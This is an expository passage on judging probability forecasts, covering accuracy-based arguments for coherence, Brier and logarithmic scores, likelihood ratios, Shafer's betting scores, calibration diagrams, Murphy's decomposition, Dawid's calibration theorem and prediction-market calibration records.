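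Joyce distinguishes guessing from estimating. Someone who guesses that a baseball player will get two hits is just as wrong if the player gets three as if he gets ten. An estimate of two is better if he gets three than if he gets ten, because estimates are judged by how close they are to the true number. Joyce argues that a full belief is like a guess and a credence is like an estimate, so credences are better the closer they are to the truth. Accuracy-first epistemology, the research programme that grew out of this idea, tries to derive the other rules for good credences from it.

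Joyce's example comes from a game that de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage devised. A miser gets a dollar for stating some probabilities and must later repay part of it as a penalty, which here is the average of the Brier scores. In the government example, the miser gives a 60 percent probability that the government falls and a 20 percent probability that it survives, which don't add up to 100 percent.

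- If the government falls, the penalty is half of 0.4² + 0.2², or 10 cents.
- If it survives, the penalty is half of 0.6² + 0.8², or 50 cents.

If the miser had said 70 percent for a fall and 30 percent for survival, the penalty would have been 9 cents after a fall and 49 cents after survival. The miser's incoherent forecast of 60 and 20 costs a cent more in either case. The better pair is easy to find, because 20 percent for survival implies 80 percent for a fall, and 70 is halfway between that and the 60 percent the miser stated for a fall. Joyce treats the penalty as distance from the truth instead of money. On this reading, 70 and 30 *accuracy-dominate* 60 and 20, meaning they are closer to the truth whichever outcome occurs.

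The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a theorem that holds for any continuous, strictly proper measure of accuracy. Each incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set, and nothing dominates a coherent set. The second half follows from propriety, because coherent people expect their own credences to be the most accurate, and they couldn't expect that if some other set were more accurate whatever happened.

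The argument is only as good as the reasons for measuring accuracy this way. Suppose exactly one of three parties will win the election, and someone gives each of them a probability of one-third. Measured by absolute error, the total penalty is 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Someone who gives all three parties 0, and so is certain that none of them will win, has a penalty of only 1. Incoherent credences would then dominate coherent ones, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A defender of Joyce's argument needs a reason to reject absolute error other than that it favours incoherent credences.

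Joyce's original proof relied on several conditions that he thought any measure of accuracy should meet. Maher, in *Joyce’s Argument for Probabilism*, argued that two of them were implausible and that the proof failed without them. In 2009 Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, accepted that some of the conditions lacked a good justification. His new argument starts from chance. He argued that the chances could match any coherent set of credences, and that someone who learned only those chances would have to adopt the matching credences, so no acceptable measure can treat them as dominated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, a similar argument supports strict propriety. Hájek objected that some credences couldn't be chances, such as those about the chances themselves. People also have credences about mathematics,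 where it is hard to see what a chance between 0 and 1 would be.

In 2016, Pettigrew instead divided the inaccuracy of a set of credences into two distances. The first is from the credences to the frequencies with which claims given the same credence are true, and the second is from those frequencies to the truth. Adding these distances, along with his other conditions, leaves the Brier score as the only acceptable measure. This result depends on adding the distances, but he had no strong reason to do that rather than combine them in some other way.

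Williams and Pettigrew, in *Accuracy and Calibration*, replace this condition with one taken from Ramsey's remark about toadstools. If three of ten toadstools are wholesome, and someone has to give each the same probability of being wholesome, 30 percent should score best. It does under the Brier score, as it did for the three wet occasions out of ten, but under absolute error 0 scores best. Williams and Pettigrew prove that a continuous measure that adds up the accuracy of separate credences passes this test exactly when it comes from a strictly proper rule.

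This is a better reason to reject absolute error, because it doesn't assume that credences should be coherent. It is most convincing when the claims are alike. If someone instead has a credence of one-third in each of three unrelated claims, about the capital of Ghana, Serena Williams's sport and the author of a novel, it is less obvious that they do best if exactly one of the claims is true.

### The reckless 99 percent

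Suppose A reached 30 percent after months of careful study, while a gambler who had read nothing about the government dreamed that it would fall and said 99 percent. After the government falls, the gambler's Brier score is 0.0001 and A's is 0.49, and their logarithmic scores are 0.01 and 1.20. By the standard that a credence is better the closer it is to the truth, the gambler's was much better than A's. Many people would take this as a reason to reject that standard.

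The usual reply, as with the lucky hunch about the red ball, is that accuracy is the aim of credence and being rational means pursuing that aim sensibly. Joyce's original principle already allows for this difference, because it requires people to hold the credences that are likely to be most accurate "in [their] best judgment". For a single draw from the bag with 30 red balls out of 100, for example, the expected Brier penalty is 0.21 for someone who says 30 percent for red and 0.69 for someone who says 99 percent. Over 100 draws, with the ball put back each time, the 99 percent forecaster can expect a lower penalty than the 30 percent forecaster on about 30 draws, by 0.49 each, and a higher one on the other 70, by 0.89 each.

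Joyce also distinguishes between criticizing a credence and criticizing the person who has it. In his 2009 paper he describes scores as tools that third parties can use to evaluate credences, and says that a poor score doesn't imply that the person should have done anything differently. A's score of 0.49 measures how far 30 percent was from the outcome, but it doesn't show that A should have given a different forecast.

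However, the calculation for the bag used a probability of 0.3, the share of red balls. A gambler who was sincerely 99 percent confident of red would use 0.99. The expected penalty would then be about 0.01 for saying 99 percent and 0.49 for saying 30 percent, so the gambler expects to be far more accurate than A. Under a strictly proper rule, anyone with coherent credences expects those credences to score best. Telling people to maximize expected accuracy by their own credences therefore rules out little besides incoherence. A critic of the gambler has to claim that 0.3 is the right probability to use in the calculation because the evidence supports it.

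Some defenders of the programme try to derive the requirement to respect the evidence from accuracy as well. They have given accuracy arguments for following known chances, for updating credences on new evidence in the standard way, and for spreading credence evenly in the absence of evidence. They hope these principles together will cover what people mean by respecting the evidence. Christopher Meacham objects that the arguments rely on different rules of rational choice, which may be incompatible, and that some of these rules aren't purely about truth. Pettigrew (2013), in *Accuracy and Evidence*, considers whether matching the evidence is a separate goal. One option he discusses is to treat it as a constraint on which credences people may choose. The gambler's 99 percent would then be unacceptable regardless of its accuracy.

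Whichever of these views is correct, anyone who gives this reply concedes that the gambler's credence was more accurate than A's, and that the score of a single forecast doesn't measure how reasonable the forecast was. Accuracy still explains why the study was worth doing, because people who examine the evidence can generally expect to get closer to the truth than people who rely on dreams.

This matters little for the bag, because anyone can count the balls and work out which forecast had the better expected accuracy, but nobody can do the same for the government. A, whose credence is 0.3, expects a Brier penalty of 0.21 for saying 30 percent and 0.30 for saying 60 percent. C, whose credence is 0.6, expects 0.33 for saying 30 percent and 0.24 for saying 60 percent. Each expects a lower penalty for their own forecast, so they can't settle which number was more reasonable by comparing expected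 scores. They would have to argue about the evidence, such as how many of the prime minister's allies were ready to leave.

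## How much one outcome says for or against a forecast

A and C can argue about the prime minister's allies, but the government's fall is also new evidence. It favours whichever forecaster gave it the higher probability, and the *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly. The ratio is 30/2, or 15 to 1, for A over B, and 60/30, or 2 to 1, for C over A. Donald Trump's win in 2016 likewise favoured a forecast of 30 percent over one of 2 percent by 15 to 1.

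Philosophers call this the law of likelihood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains that the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If A had said 3 percent and B 0.2 percent, the fall would still have favoured A by 15 to 1, even though both had thought it very unlikely.

If the government had survived, the outcome would have favoured B by only 1.4 to 1, because B gave survival 98 percent and A gave it 70. The forecasts are 28 points apart for either outcome, but the ratio for a fall is 15 to 1, since A gave it 30 percent and B gave it 2. Both forecasters expected the government to survive, so its survival could hardly separate them. Even if B had given a fall 0 percent, survival would have favoured B by only 1/0.7, or about 1.43 to 1. It would take about eight surviving governments,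 each with the same pair of forecasts and unrelated to the others, to cancel the evidence from one fall, because 1.4 to the eighth power is about 15. For the same reason, a year without an AI catastrophe is only weak evidence against someone who gave one a probability of a few percent for that year.

The gap between two logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio. After the fall, B's penalty exceeds A's by 3.91 − 1.20 = 2.71, which is ln 15. After a survival, A's penalty would have exceeded B's by ln 1.4, or 0.34. Because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, the gap between two forecasters' total scores on unrelated events is the logarithm of their combined likelihood ratio. MacKay (2025) points out in *Who has the best probabilities?* that only the logarithmic score gives the same result whether independent events are scored separately or together.

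### How much trust A and B had beforehand

What people should think of A and B after the fall also depends on how much they trusted each of them before it. Trust here can mean the weight that someone gives each forecaster's number when forming their own opinion. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

odds on A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

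Someone who trusted A and B equally beforehand would favor A by 15 to 1 after the government fell, a weight of 15/16, or about 94 percent. If the government had survived, their weight on B would have risen only from 50 to 58 percent.

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) applies the same rule to bettors who stake whatever fraction of their money maximizes the expected logarithm of their wealth, a strategy named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly. Suppose A and B have $50 each and bet against each other. A thinks a ticket that pays $1 if the government falls is worth 30 cents, and B thinks it is worth 2 cents. Their bets balance at a price of 16 cents, the average of their forecasts, with A staking $8.33 on a fall and B staking $43.75 on survival. When the government falls, A has $93.75 and B has $6.25, so A holds the same 94 percent of the money.

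Suppose B had such a good reputation that someone trusted B over A by 99 to 1. The fall changes those odds to 99 to 15, which leaves about 87 percent of the weight on B. The person still favors B but has taken the outcome into account, since the weight on A has risen from 1 percent to 13 percent. A second, unrelated surprise of the same size would raise the weight on A to 69 percent.

The 94 percent figure also depends on leaving C out. If each of the three forecasters started with a third of the weight, the fall would leave C with 65 percent, A with 33 and B with 2. A's weight would barely change, because C would gain about as much as B lost.

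Prior trust also limits how much credibility the gambler who dreamed of a fall and said 99 percent can gain when the fall happens. The gambler gave the fall 3.3 times the probability that A did, so someone who had given the gambler one chance in a thousand of being the better guide should now give about one in 300.

### Testing a forecast without a rival

Suppose B's 2 percent had been the only forecast. Many people would still think that the government's fall counted against it, but a likelihood ratio needs a second forecast to compare it with. The statistician Richard Royall accepted this and held that observations are never evidence about a single hypothesis on its own. *BREAKING THE (Royall) LAW! (of likelihood) (C)* (2014) quotes him and objects that a comparison alone doesn't show whether there is evidence against either hypothesis. *BREAKING THE LAW! (of likelihood)* (2014) objects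 that a better-fitting rival is easy to find afterwards. Once the government has fallen, anyone can imagine a forecaster who said 100 percent, and the fall favours that forecaster over A, B and C.

*Cournot's principle*, an older idea named after the nineteenth-century French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot, offers a way to test a forecast without comparing it with a rival. It holds that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. If it does happen, there is reason to reject the forecast. According to Shafer and Vovk's *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006), Jacob Bernoulli used the principle in 1713, but Cournot seems to have been the first to say that probability theory gets its empirical meaning only from ruling such events out. A weaker version holds that very improbable events happen very rarely in repeated trials, but only the stronger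 version applies to a one-off case such as a single government.

It is hard to decide what counts as very small. The naturalist Buffon treated an event with a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as morally certain, which puts the limit at 1 in 10,000. The mathematician Émile Borel thought one in a million negligible on the human scale. B's 2 percent is far above both limits, so the fall wouldn't discredit B by their standards, but it would by the 5 percent threshold that many statisticians use. A fixed threshold such as 5 percent also treats a forecast of 4 percent and a forecast of one in a billion as equally bad if the event happens.

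The statistician Glenn Shafer replaces the threshold with a scale. In *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), he treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices at which anyone may buy bets. At B's price, a ticket that pays $1 if the government falls costs 2 cents, so a critic who spends a dollar gets 50 tickets and collects $50 in November. Shafer calls the factor by which critics multiply the money they risk their *betting score*. He suggests that a score of 5 might merit attention and that 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive, so 50 is substantial but not conclusive evidence against B. At A's price, a dollar would have bought only three and a third tickets, and no bet on this government could have reached a score of 5 against A, whatever happened.

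Shafer also shows that every betting score is a likelihood ratio. The critic who turned $1 into $50 would have got nothing if the government had survived, so this was the bet of someone certain that it would fall, and 50 is the ratio of 100 percent to B's 2. Someone who agreed with A would want a more cautious bet, which pays $15 after a fall and 71 cents after a survival. At B's prices it costs

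0.02 × $15 + 0.98 × $0.71 = $1

The bet's two payoffs are the likelihood ratios for A over B, 15 if the government falls and 1/1.4 if it survives. So a critic who tests B by betting introduces a rival forecast by choosing the bet. If the government falls, the score is 50 or 15, depending on which bet the critic chose. *There are natural scores* (2021), a published comment on Shafer's proposal, recommends that researchers justify their betting score by the aims of their study, because mathematics alone allows an unlimited number of scores.

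### Why someone must name the event beforehand

A bet counts only if the critic places it before the outcome is known. Afterwards, it is easy to describe what happened in a way that everyone would have thought very improbable, for example that the government fell on a Tuesday, by three votes, over fishing quotas. A and C would also have given that description a tiny probability, and it would be absurd to reject their forecasts because of it.

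Shafer (2024), in *Modernizing Cournot's Principle*, illustrates the problem with a lottery that draws five numbers between 1 and 90, which allows 43,949,268 combinations if the order doesn't matter. Every draw produces a combination that had less than one chance in 43 million. Many philosophers and mathematicians consider this a decisive objection to Cournot's principle, and Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms call the principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". Shafer replies that the principle should apply only to simple predictions that someone actually makes in advance, and nobody can make separate predictions about millions of combinations. If someone names one combination before the draw and it comes up, suspicion is reasonable.

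Naming events beforehand isn't enough if the critic names many of them. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) warns that at least one of many improbable events may become likely to happen. If B correctly gives 2 percent to each of 50 independent events, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 percent. A critic who bets a dollar on each and wins once has spent $50 to get $50 back, a betting score of 1. If the critic then mentions only the winning bet, the score appears to be 50.

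### The winner among many forecasters

Picking out a forecaster after the event causes a similar problem, because an extreme forecast always scores best on a single outcome. If 300 people each give a probability that the government will fall, and it does, whoever gave the highest number gets the best score. If it survives, whoever gave the lowest does.

More outcomes help less than one might expect. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated contests of 100 questions. He set the true probabilities himself, so he knew how accurate each contestant was. In contests between two people, a contestant who was typically 10 percentage points away from the true probabilities beat one who was typically 15 points away 78 percent of the time. When there were 300 contestants, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate,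 and the most accurate contestants never won.

He explains this with a simpler case in which every event has a true probability of 50 percent. A perfect forecaster always says 50 and gets a total Brier score of exactly 25. Someone who says 40 or 60 at random has an expected score of 26, which is worse, but has about a 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster because the errors may happen to match the outcomes. The best forecasters all give nearly the same numbers and get nearly the same scores, but a large crowd of less accurate forecasters is likely to include someone lucky enough to beat them.

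Aldous's result depends on his assumptions. When even the best contestants were typically 15 points off, the more accurate ones did win more often, but less reliably than one might guess. He also assumed that contestants make independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, so fewer of them would win by luck.

MacKay, a mathematician at the University of York, won his department's forecasting contest for the 2010 football World Cup. His average Brier score was 0.002 better than that of the runner-up, who had been copying the bookmakers' odds. MacKay's rule of thumb is that, over 64 matches, a winner needs a lead of more than about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster. He concluded that he had probably been lucky.

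### Forecasts of a whole range

One outcome can be a much harder test if the forecast covers a range of results, such as vote shares, numbers of seats or dates. Suppose Farah and Georg each use a normal distribution, or bell curve, to forecast a candidate's share of the vote in a two-candidate election. Farah centres hers on 52 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and Georg centres his on 56 with a standard deviation of 6. In both forecasts, 50 percent is one standard deviation below the centre, so both give the candidate an 84 percent chance of winning. A win or a loss therefore can't favour one forecast over the other.

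The vote share can be evidence for one forecast over another if each gives a probability curve for it. The likelihood ratio is the height of one curve at the actual vote share divided by the height of the other.

| Candidate's share | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 53 percent | 3 to 1 for Farah |
| 57 percent | 7 to 1 for Georg |
| 58 percent | 28 to 1 for Georg |
| 60 percent | about 800 to 1 for Georg |

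The candidate wins in all four cases. As with A and B, the possible gains and losses are very unequal. Farah can never lead by more than about 4 to 1, because Georg's wide curve gives a fair amount of probability to every result she considers likely, but there is no limit to how far she can fall behind.

Farah's forecast can also fail badly without a rival forecast to compare it with. She gave a probability of only 0.27 percent to a result at least three standard deviations from her centre, in either direction. If the candidate got 58 percent, a critic who had bet on such a miss at her odds would multiply the stake by about 370. If Farah had published only her 84 percent chance of a win, the best possible bet at her odds would have returned $1.19 for each dollar when the candidate won. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) describes a standard way of locating a result within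 a forecast, which is to calculate how much of the forecast's probability lies at or below it. For a share of 58 percent, that figure is 99.9 percent for Farah, at the very edge of her forecast, and 63 percent for Georg. The same calculation works for seats, including the range that the Economist gives for the 2026 midterms.

A detailed result does little to distinguish two forecasts that are nearly the same. In one of Shafer's examples, two hypotheses predict a quantity with a standard deviation of 10, but one centres it on 0 and the other on 1. The result is 30. This favours the hypothesis centred on 1 by only 1.34 to 1, because a result that high is almost as unlikely under that hypothesis as under the other. The evidence against the hypothesis centred on 0 would look strong if that hypothesis were considered alone, since it gave only about one chance in 740 to a result that high.

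Election forecasters can nearly agree on the vote share even when their win probabilities look quite different. *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing* (2024) calculates that a 10-point difference in win probability can come from a difference of only about 0.4 points in predicted vote share. Suppose one forecaster expects a candidate to get 50.2 percent of the vote and another expects 49.8, each with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Their win probabilities are about 55 and 45 percent. If the candidate wins comfortably with 52 percent, the win alone favours the more optimistic forecaster by 1.2 to 1, and taking the exact vote share into account raises the ratio only to 1.4 to 1.

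## Measuring calibration across many forecasts

The government's fall couldn't show that A's 30 percent was wrong, but if A has given 30 percent to a hundred other events, we can count how many of them happened. A is well *calibrated* if about 30 percent of them did, and if A's other probabilities also match how often the events given those probabilities happened. This check compares A's probabilities only with outcomes, so it doesn't need a rival forecaster or a true probability for each event.

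Calibration matters to people who act on forecasts. *Practical foundations for probability* (Höltgen, 2024) gives the example of someone who loses 1 point for carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 3 points for getting wet without one. They do best to carry it whenever the probability of rain is above 25 percent. Suppose the forecast is 30 percent on 100 days. If it rains on 30 of them, carrying the umbrella every day loses 70 points and leaving it at home loses 90. If it rains on only 20, carrying it loses 80 points and leaving it at home loses 60, so anyone who trusted the forecast made the wrong choice.

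### Drawing a reliability diagram

The first step is to set a rule for which forecasts count, before looking at how they turned out. Forecasters who choose their own examples afterwards tend to remember their successes. Many also revise their numbers as the deadline approaches, so the rule has to specify a time, such as 30 days before the deadline. It should also select questions by their deadlines, not by when their answers became known. A question about whether a government will fall by the end of the year can be answered "yes" in March, but it can't be answered "no" until the year ends. Anyone who checks in June and counts only the settled questions will therefore get too high a share of "yes" answers.

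Next, the assessor sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, and works out each group's average forecast and the share of its events that happened. Using the middle of the range instead of the average forecast can be misleading, as a commenter on *Empirical calibration of Polymarket* pointed out. If the forecasts between 0 and 10 percent average 1 percent, and 1 percent of the events happen, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but using the midpoint of 5 percent would make the forecasts look 4 points too high.

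A *reliability diagram* plots these results, with the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. An overconfident forecaster's points lie above the diagonal at low probabilities and below it at high ones, because events given a 10 percent chance happen more often than that and events given a 90 percent chance happen less often. Underconfident forecasters show the opposite pattern. Each point needs an error bar to show how far luck alone could have moved it.

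Researchers often reduce the diagram to a single number, the *expected calibration error*. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) defines it as the average gap between the forecasts and the observed frequencies, ignoring the sign of each gap. Groups with more forecasts count for more. If half the forecasts are in a group with no gap and the other half are in a group with a gap of 10 points, the expected calibration error is 5 points.

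### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

Calibration is only part of what makes forecasts accurate. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) how to divide an average Brier score into three parts:

average Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

*Miscalibration* is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency in each group. *Discrimination* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate. Forecasters discriminate well if the events they call likely happen much more often than the ones they call unlikely. *Base-rate uncertainty* is the base rate multiplied by 1 minus the base rate. It depends only on the events and is greatest when half of them happen.

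Suppose someone makes 200 forecasts:

| Forecast | Number of forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 100 | 30 | 30 percent |
| 70 percent | 100 | 60 | 60 percent |

In total 90 of the 200 events happened, so the base rate is 0.45. Each group contains half the forecasts, which gives

- Miscalibration: ½(0.30 − 0.30)² + ½(0.70 − 0.60)² = 0.005
- Discrimination: ½(0.30 − 0.45)² + ½(0.60 − 0.45)² = 0.0225
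- Base-rate uncertainty: 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

The average Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.23. Averaging the 200 penalties directly gives the same answer.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives an easier way to understand these terms. If the forecaster had said 60 percent instead of 70 for the second group, the average score would have been 0.225. The improvement of 0.005 is the miscalibration. If the forecaster had ignored the differences between the events and said 45 percent every time, the score would have been 0.2475. The discrimination is the difference between this score and 0.225, which is 0.0225.

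A perfectly calibrated forecaster can therefore have a Brier score above zero. Forecasts of 30 and 60 percent would have been perfectly calibrated on these events and scored 0.225. Forecasting 45 percent every time would also have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.2475. Only someone who gave 100 percent to all the events that happened and 0 percent to all the others would have scored 0. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, an analysis of a forecasting platform's older questions on AI, notes that a perfectly calibrated forecaster can score close to 0.25 if the questions are uncertain enough.

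The base-rate term also makes it risky to compare scores on different sets of questions. If only 5 percent of the events happen, someone who says 5 percent every time scores 0.0475 without distinguishing the events that happen from those that don't. That score is far better than the 0.23 in the example, but it takes less skill.

### How many forecasts a test needs

In a group of n independent forecasts with the same stated probability p, the standard error of the observed frequency is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95 percent margin is about twice that. For forecasts of 30 percent:

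| Number of forecasts | Standard error | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.2 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 9 points |
| 320 | 2.6 points | 5 points |
| 2,000 | 1.0 point | 2 points |

These numbers are for a single group, so a forecaster who uses the whole range from 0 to 100 percent needs thousands of forecasts for a precise diagram. In the example, 60 of the 100 events given 70 percent happened. If 70 percent had been right for all of them, the chance of a miss of at least 10 points in either direction would have been about 4 percent, so the result suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. With ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has about a 40 percent chance that at least one 95 percent error bar misses the diagonal.

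Luck also inflates the miscalibration term, because the term squares the gaps, so gaps in opposite directions can't cancel out. Even if 30 and 70 percent had been exactly right, the expected miscalibration in the example would have been 0.21/100, or 0.0021. Correcting the forecasts after seeing the outcomes also removes this part of the penalty, but the same luck won't recur in new forecasts. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the decomposition therefore overstates how much a forecaster could improve their score by recalibrating.

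Low probabilities are especially hard to check. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 100 independent events and none of them happens, the forecasts look fine, because there was a 37 percent chance of seeing no events if 1 percent was right. But that chance would have been 90 percent if the right number was 0.1 percent, so the record can't reliably distinguish the two.

All these figures assume that the events are independent. If a polling error affects ten races on the same night, ten forecasts may fail together, and they provide less evidence than ten unrelated failures. For batches of m forecasts whose outcomes have a correlation of r within each batch, a common approximation is

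effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 100 forecasts come in ten batches of ten, and outcomes within each batch have a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent forecasts is 100/5.5, or about 18. For forecasts of 30 percent, this raises the standard error of the observed frequency from 4.6 percentage points to almost 11. This badly affects election forecasters, because the outcomes of their many forecasts are decided on only a few election nights.

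Prediction markets are a more extreme example. People trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 62 cents is often read as a probability of 62 percent. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on two large markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. Many trades are in the same contract, and many contracts are about the same event. In one of Le's tests, 4.9 million political trades on Kalshi fell into only 850 groups of related contracts. Allowing for this overlap made the standard errors about 50 times larger than they would be if every trade were treated as independent. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, this is like dividing the number of observations by 2,500.

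### How the choice of groups changes the result

Combining different kinds of questions can hide errors in opposite directions. Le estimated that political events priced at 75 cents on Kalshi happened 89 percent of the time, and weather events at the same price 69 percent. In an equal mixture of the two, 79 percent of the events would have happened, which would make the market look fairly well calibrated on both.

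Grouping forecasts by when people made them can also reveal errors. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* looks at a site where people bet play money and finds that they overestimated the probability of "yes" by about 8 percentage points early in a market's life, 6 points halfway through and 1 point near the end. Most of this error would not appear in a single diagram of the final prices.

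Even the wording of the questions can change measured calibration and discrimination. If the second group of questions in the example had been about the opposite outcomes, the 70 percent forecasts would have been 30 percent forecasts. Then 30 + 40 = 70 of the 200 events, or 35 percent, would have happened. Miscalibration would have been 0.05² = 0.0025, discrimination 0 and base-rate uncertainty 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. The average Brier score would still have been 0.23, since the forecasts and outcomes are logically the same, but the forecaster would have seemed better calibrated and unable to discriminate.

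Using more groups doesn't solve these problems. If each forecast has its own group, the observed frequency is just the outcome, so the miscalibration term equals the whole Brier score and discrimination equals base-rate uncertainty, whoever made the forecasts. With fewer, wider groups, forecasts within a group can differ. Siegert explains that replacing them with their average generally changes the Brier score, so Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly to the original score. Assessors can avoid some of these problems by fitting a smooth curve to the forecasts and outcomes instead of grouping them, but the result then depends on the kind of curve they choose.

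### Why coherent forecasters must expect to be calibrated

De Finetti required only that people's probabilities be coherent, and it isn't obvious why someone who accepts only that requirement should care about calibration. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that coherent forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast must assign probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run.

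In Dawid's calibration theorem, a forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, every day, knowing what has happened on all the days before. A critic selects days to test, using any rule that relies only on information available when the forecast is made, such as "days with a forecast close to 30 percent" or "Tuesdays after two wet days". The rule can't depend on the outcome being forecast, because the critic could then select only the dry days. If the rule selects infinitely many days, a coherent forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that the gap between the average forecast on those days and the share of them that are wet will shrink to zero.

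The proof relies on forecasters expecting their errors to cancel out. Someone who says 30 percent expects the outcome to be 0.7 above the forecast with probability 0.3 and 0.3 below it with probability 0.7, so the expected error is 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0. This is true whatever happened on earlier days, because the forecast already takes those days into account. The errors are therefore uncorrelated under the forecaster's own probabilities, and their variances add. Each variance is at most 1/4, so the average error over n days has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). That is 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. Dawid uses a stronger theorem about such sequences to show that the average error converges to zero with probability 1.

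The theorem doesn't require the weather on different days to be independent, but it does require feedback. Someone might give a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning each of 50 states on the same night, while being sure that all 50 will go the same way. That person is coherent, but is certain that the observed frequency will be either 0 or 100 percent rather than 70.

A forecaster with feedback who turns out to be badly calibrated over a long series has had a result that their own probabilities gave almost no chance. This reasoning resembles Cournot's principle, and Dawid likewise says that the critic should choose the test in advance. A failure discredits the whole set of forecasts, including those for days outside the test. Passing is much less impressive. In later work Dawid calls the simplest version of the test a minimal "sanity check", and someone who always announces the long-run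 frequency of rain can pass it.

The theorem also implies that coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run, however bad their record so far. Suppose rain has followed only 20 percent of a forecaster's 30 percent forecasts. Lowering the next 30 percent forecast to 20 seems sensible, but it is incoherent if the 30 percent already takes the past record into account, as coherence requires. Dawid found this certainty about calibration so implausible that he became less confident that coherence applies universally. He suggested that people should treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system, which they would modify or discard if it kept failing.

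In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane thought the theorem less troubling. He argued that no human could have the probabilities it assumes, because that would require remembering everything and deciding beforehand how to respond to every possible discovery. He also pointed out that no finite record can contradict a claim about an infinite one. But the limit of 5 points after 100 days applies to a finite record, and a gap of 25 points would be five standard deviations.

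Dawid had left open whether a coherent forecasting method could correct itself well enough to be calibrated whatever happened. Oakes (1985) showed that none could. For any method, the weather could follow a rule that defeats it, such as making rain 80 percent likely whenever the forecast is 30 percent, and 30 percent likely whenever it is 70. Calibration is still possible in practice, since the weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but coherence can't guarantee it. *The calibration question* (1984) raises a different objection, arguing that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event.

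### Recent calibration records

Dawid cites a 1977 study by Murphy and Robert Winkler, which found that experienced weather forecasters were well calibrated on the whole.

For prediction markets, Le gives results from Kalshi up to the end of 2025, weighting each price by the number of contracts traded:

| Subject | Questions in the data | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
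|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 6,609 | 11.7 points | 0.119 | 0.024 | 0.147 |
| Entertainment | 7,212 | 2.2 points | 0.160 | 0.001 | 0.087 |
| Finance | 38,058 | 1.6 points | 0.156 | 0.000 | 0.083 |
| Weather | 26,911 | 1.6 points | 0.172 | 0.000 | 0.057 |
| Sports | 55,637 | 0.8 points | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Cryptocurrency | 76,181 | 0.7 points | 0.174 | 0.000 | 0.073 |

Political prices had by far the worst calibration but the best Brier score, because they separated events that happened from events that didn't well enough to outweigh their miscalibration. Sports prices separated the two much less well, so they had the worst score despite being almost perfectly calibrated.

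The political prices were too close to 50 percent. Le describes this by fitting a line to the log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). For political contracts about a week before the answer was known, the best fit multiplied the log odds by 1.83, which turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 83 percent. The same was true on Polymarket, so the pattern probably isn't peculiar to Kalshi. The 11.7 points are less certain than you would expect from the number of questions, because many of the questions were related and a few very large trades had a lot of influence.

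Sports prices were more reliable at some times than at others. In *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, Moshrefi (2026) studied 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of sports matches. In the last ten minutes before a market settled, observed frequencies jumped from low to high over a narrow range of prices, instead of rising steadily with the price. Bets that several teams would all win their separate games were also overpriced relative to the individual games, and the excess grew with the number of games.

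*Empirical calibration of Polymarket* reports a Brier score of just 0.025 over 7,661 questions, with prices well calibrated at the extremes but too low in the middle. A calibrated forecaster can average 0.025 only if most forecasts are close to 0 or 100 percent, so the score reflects how settled the questions were as much as the traders' skill.

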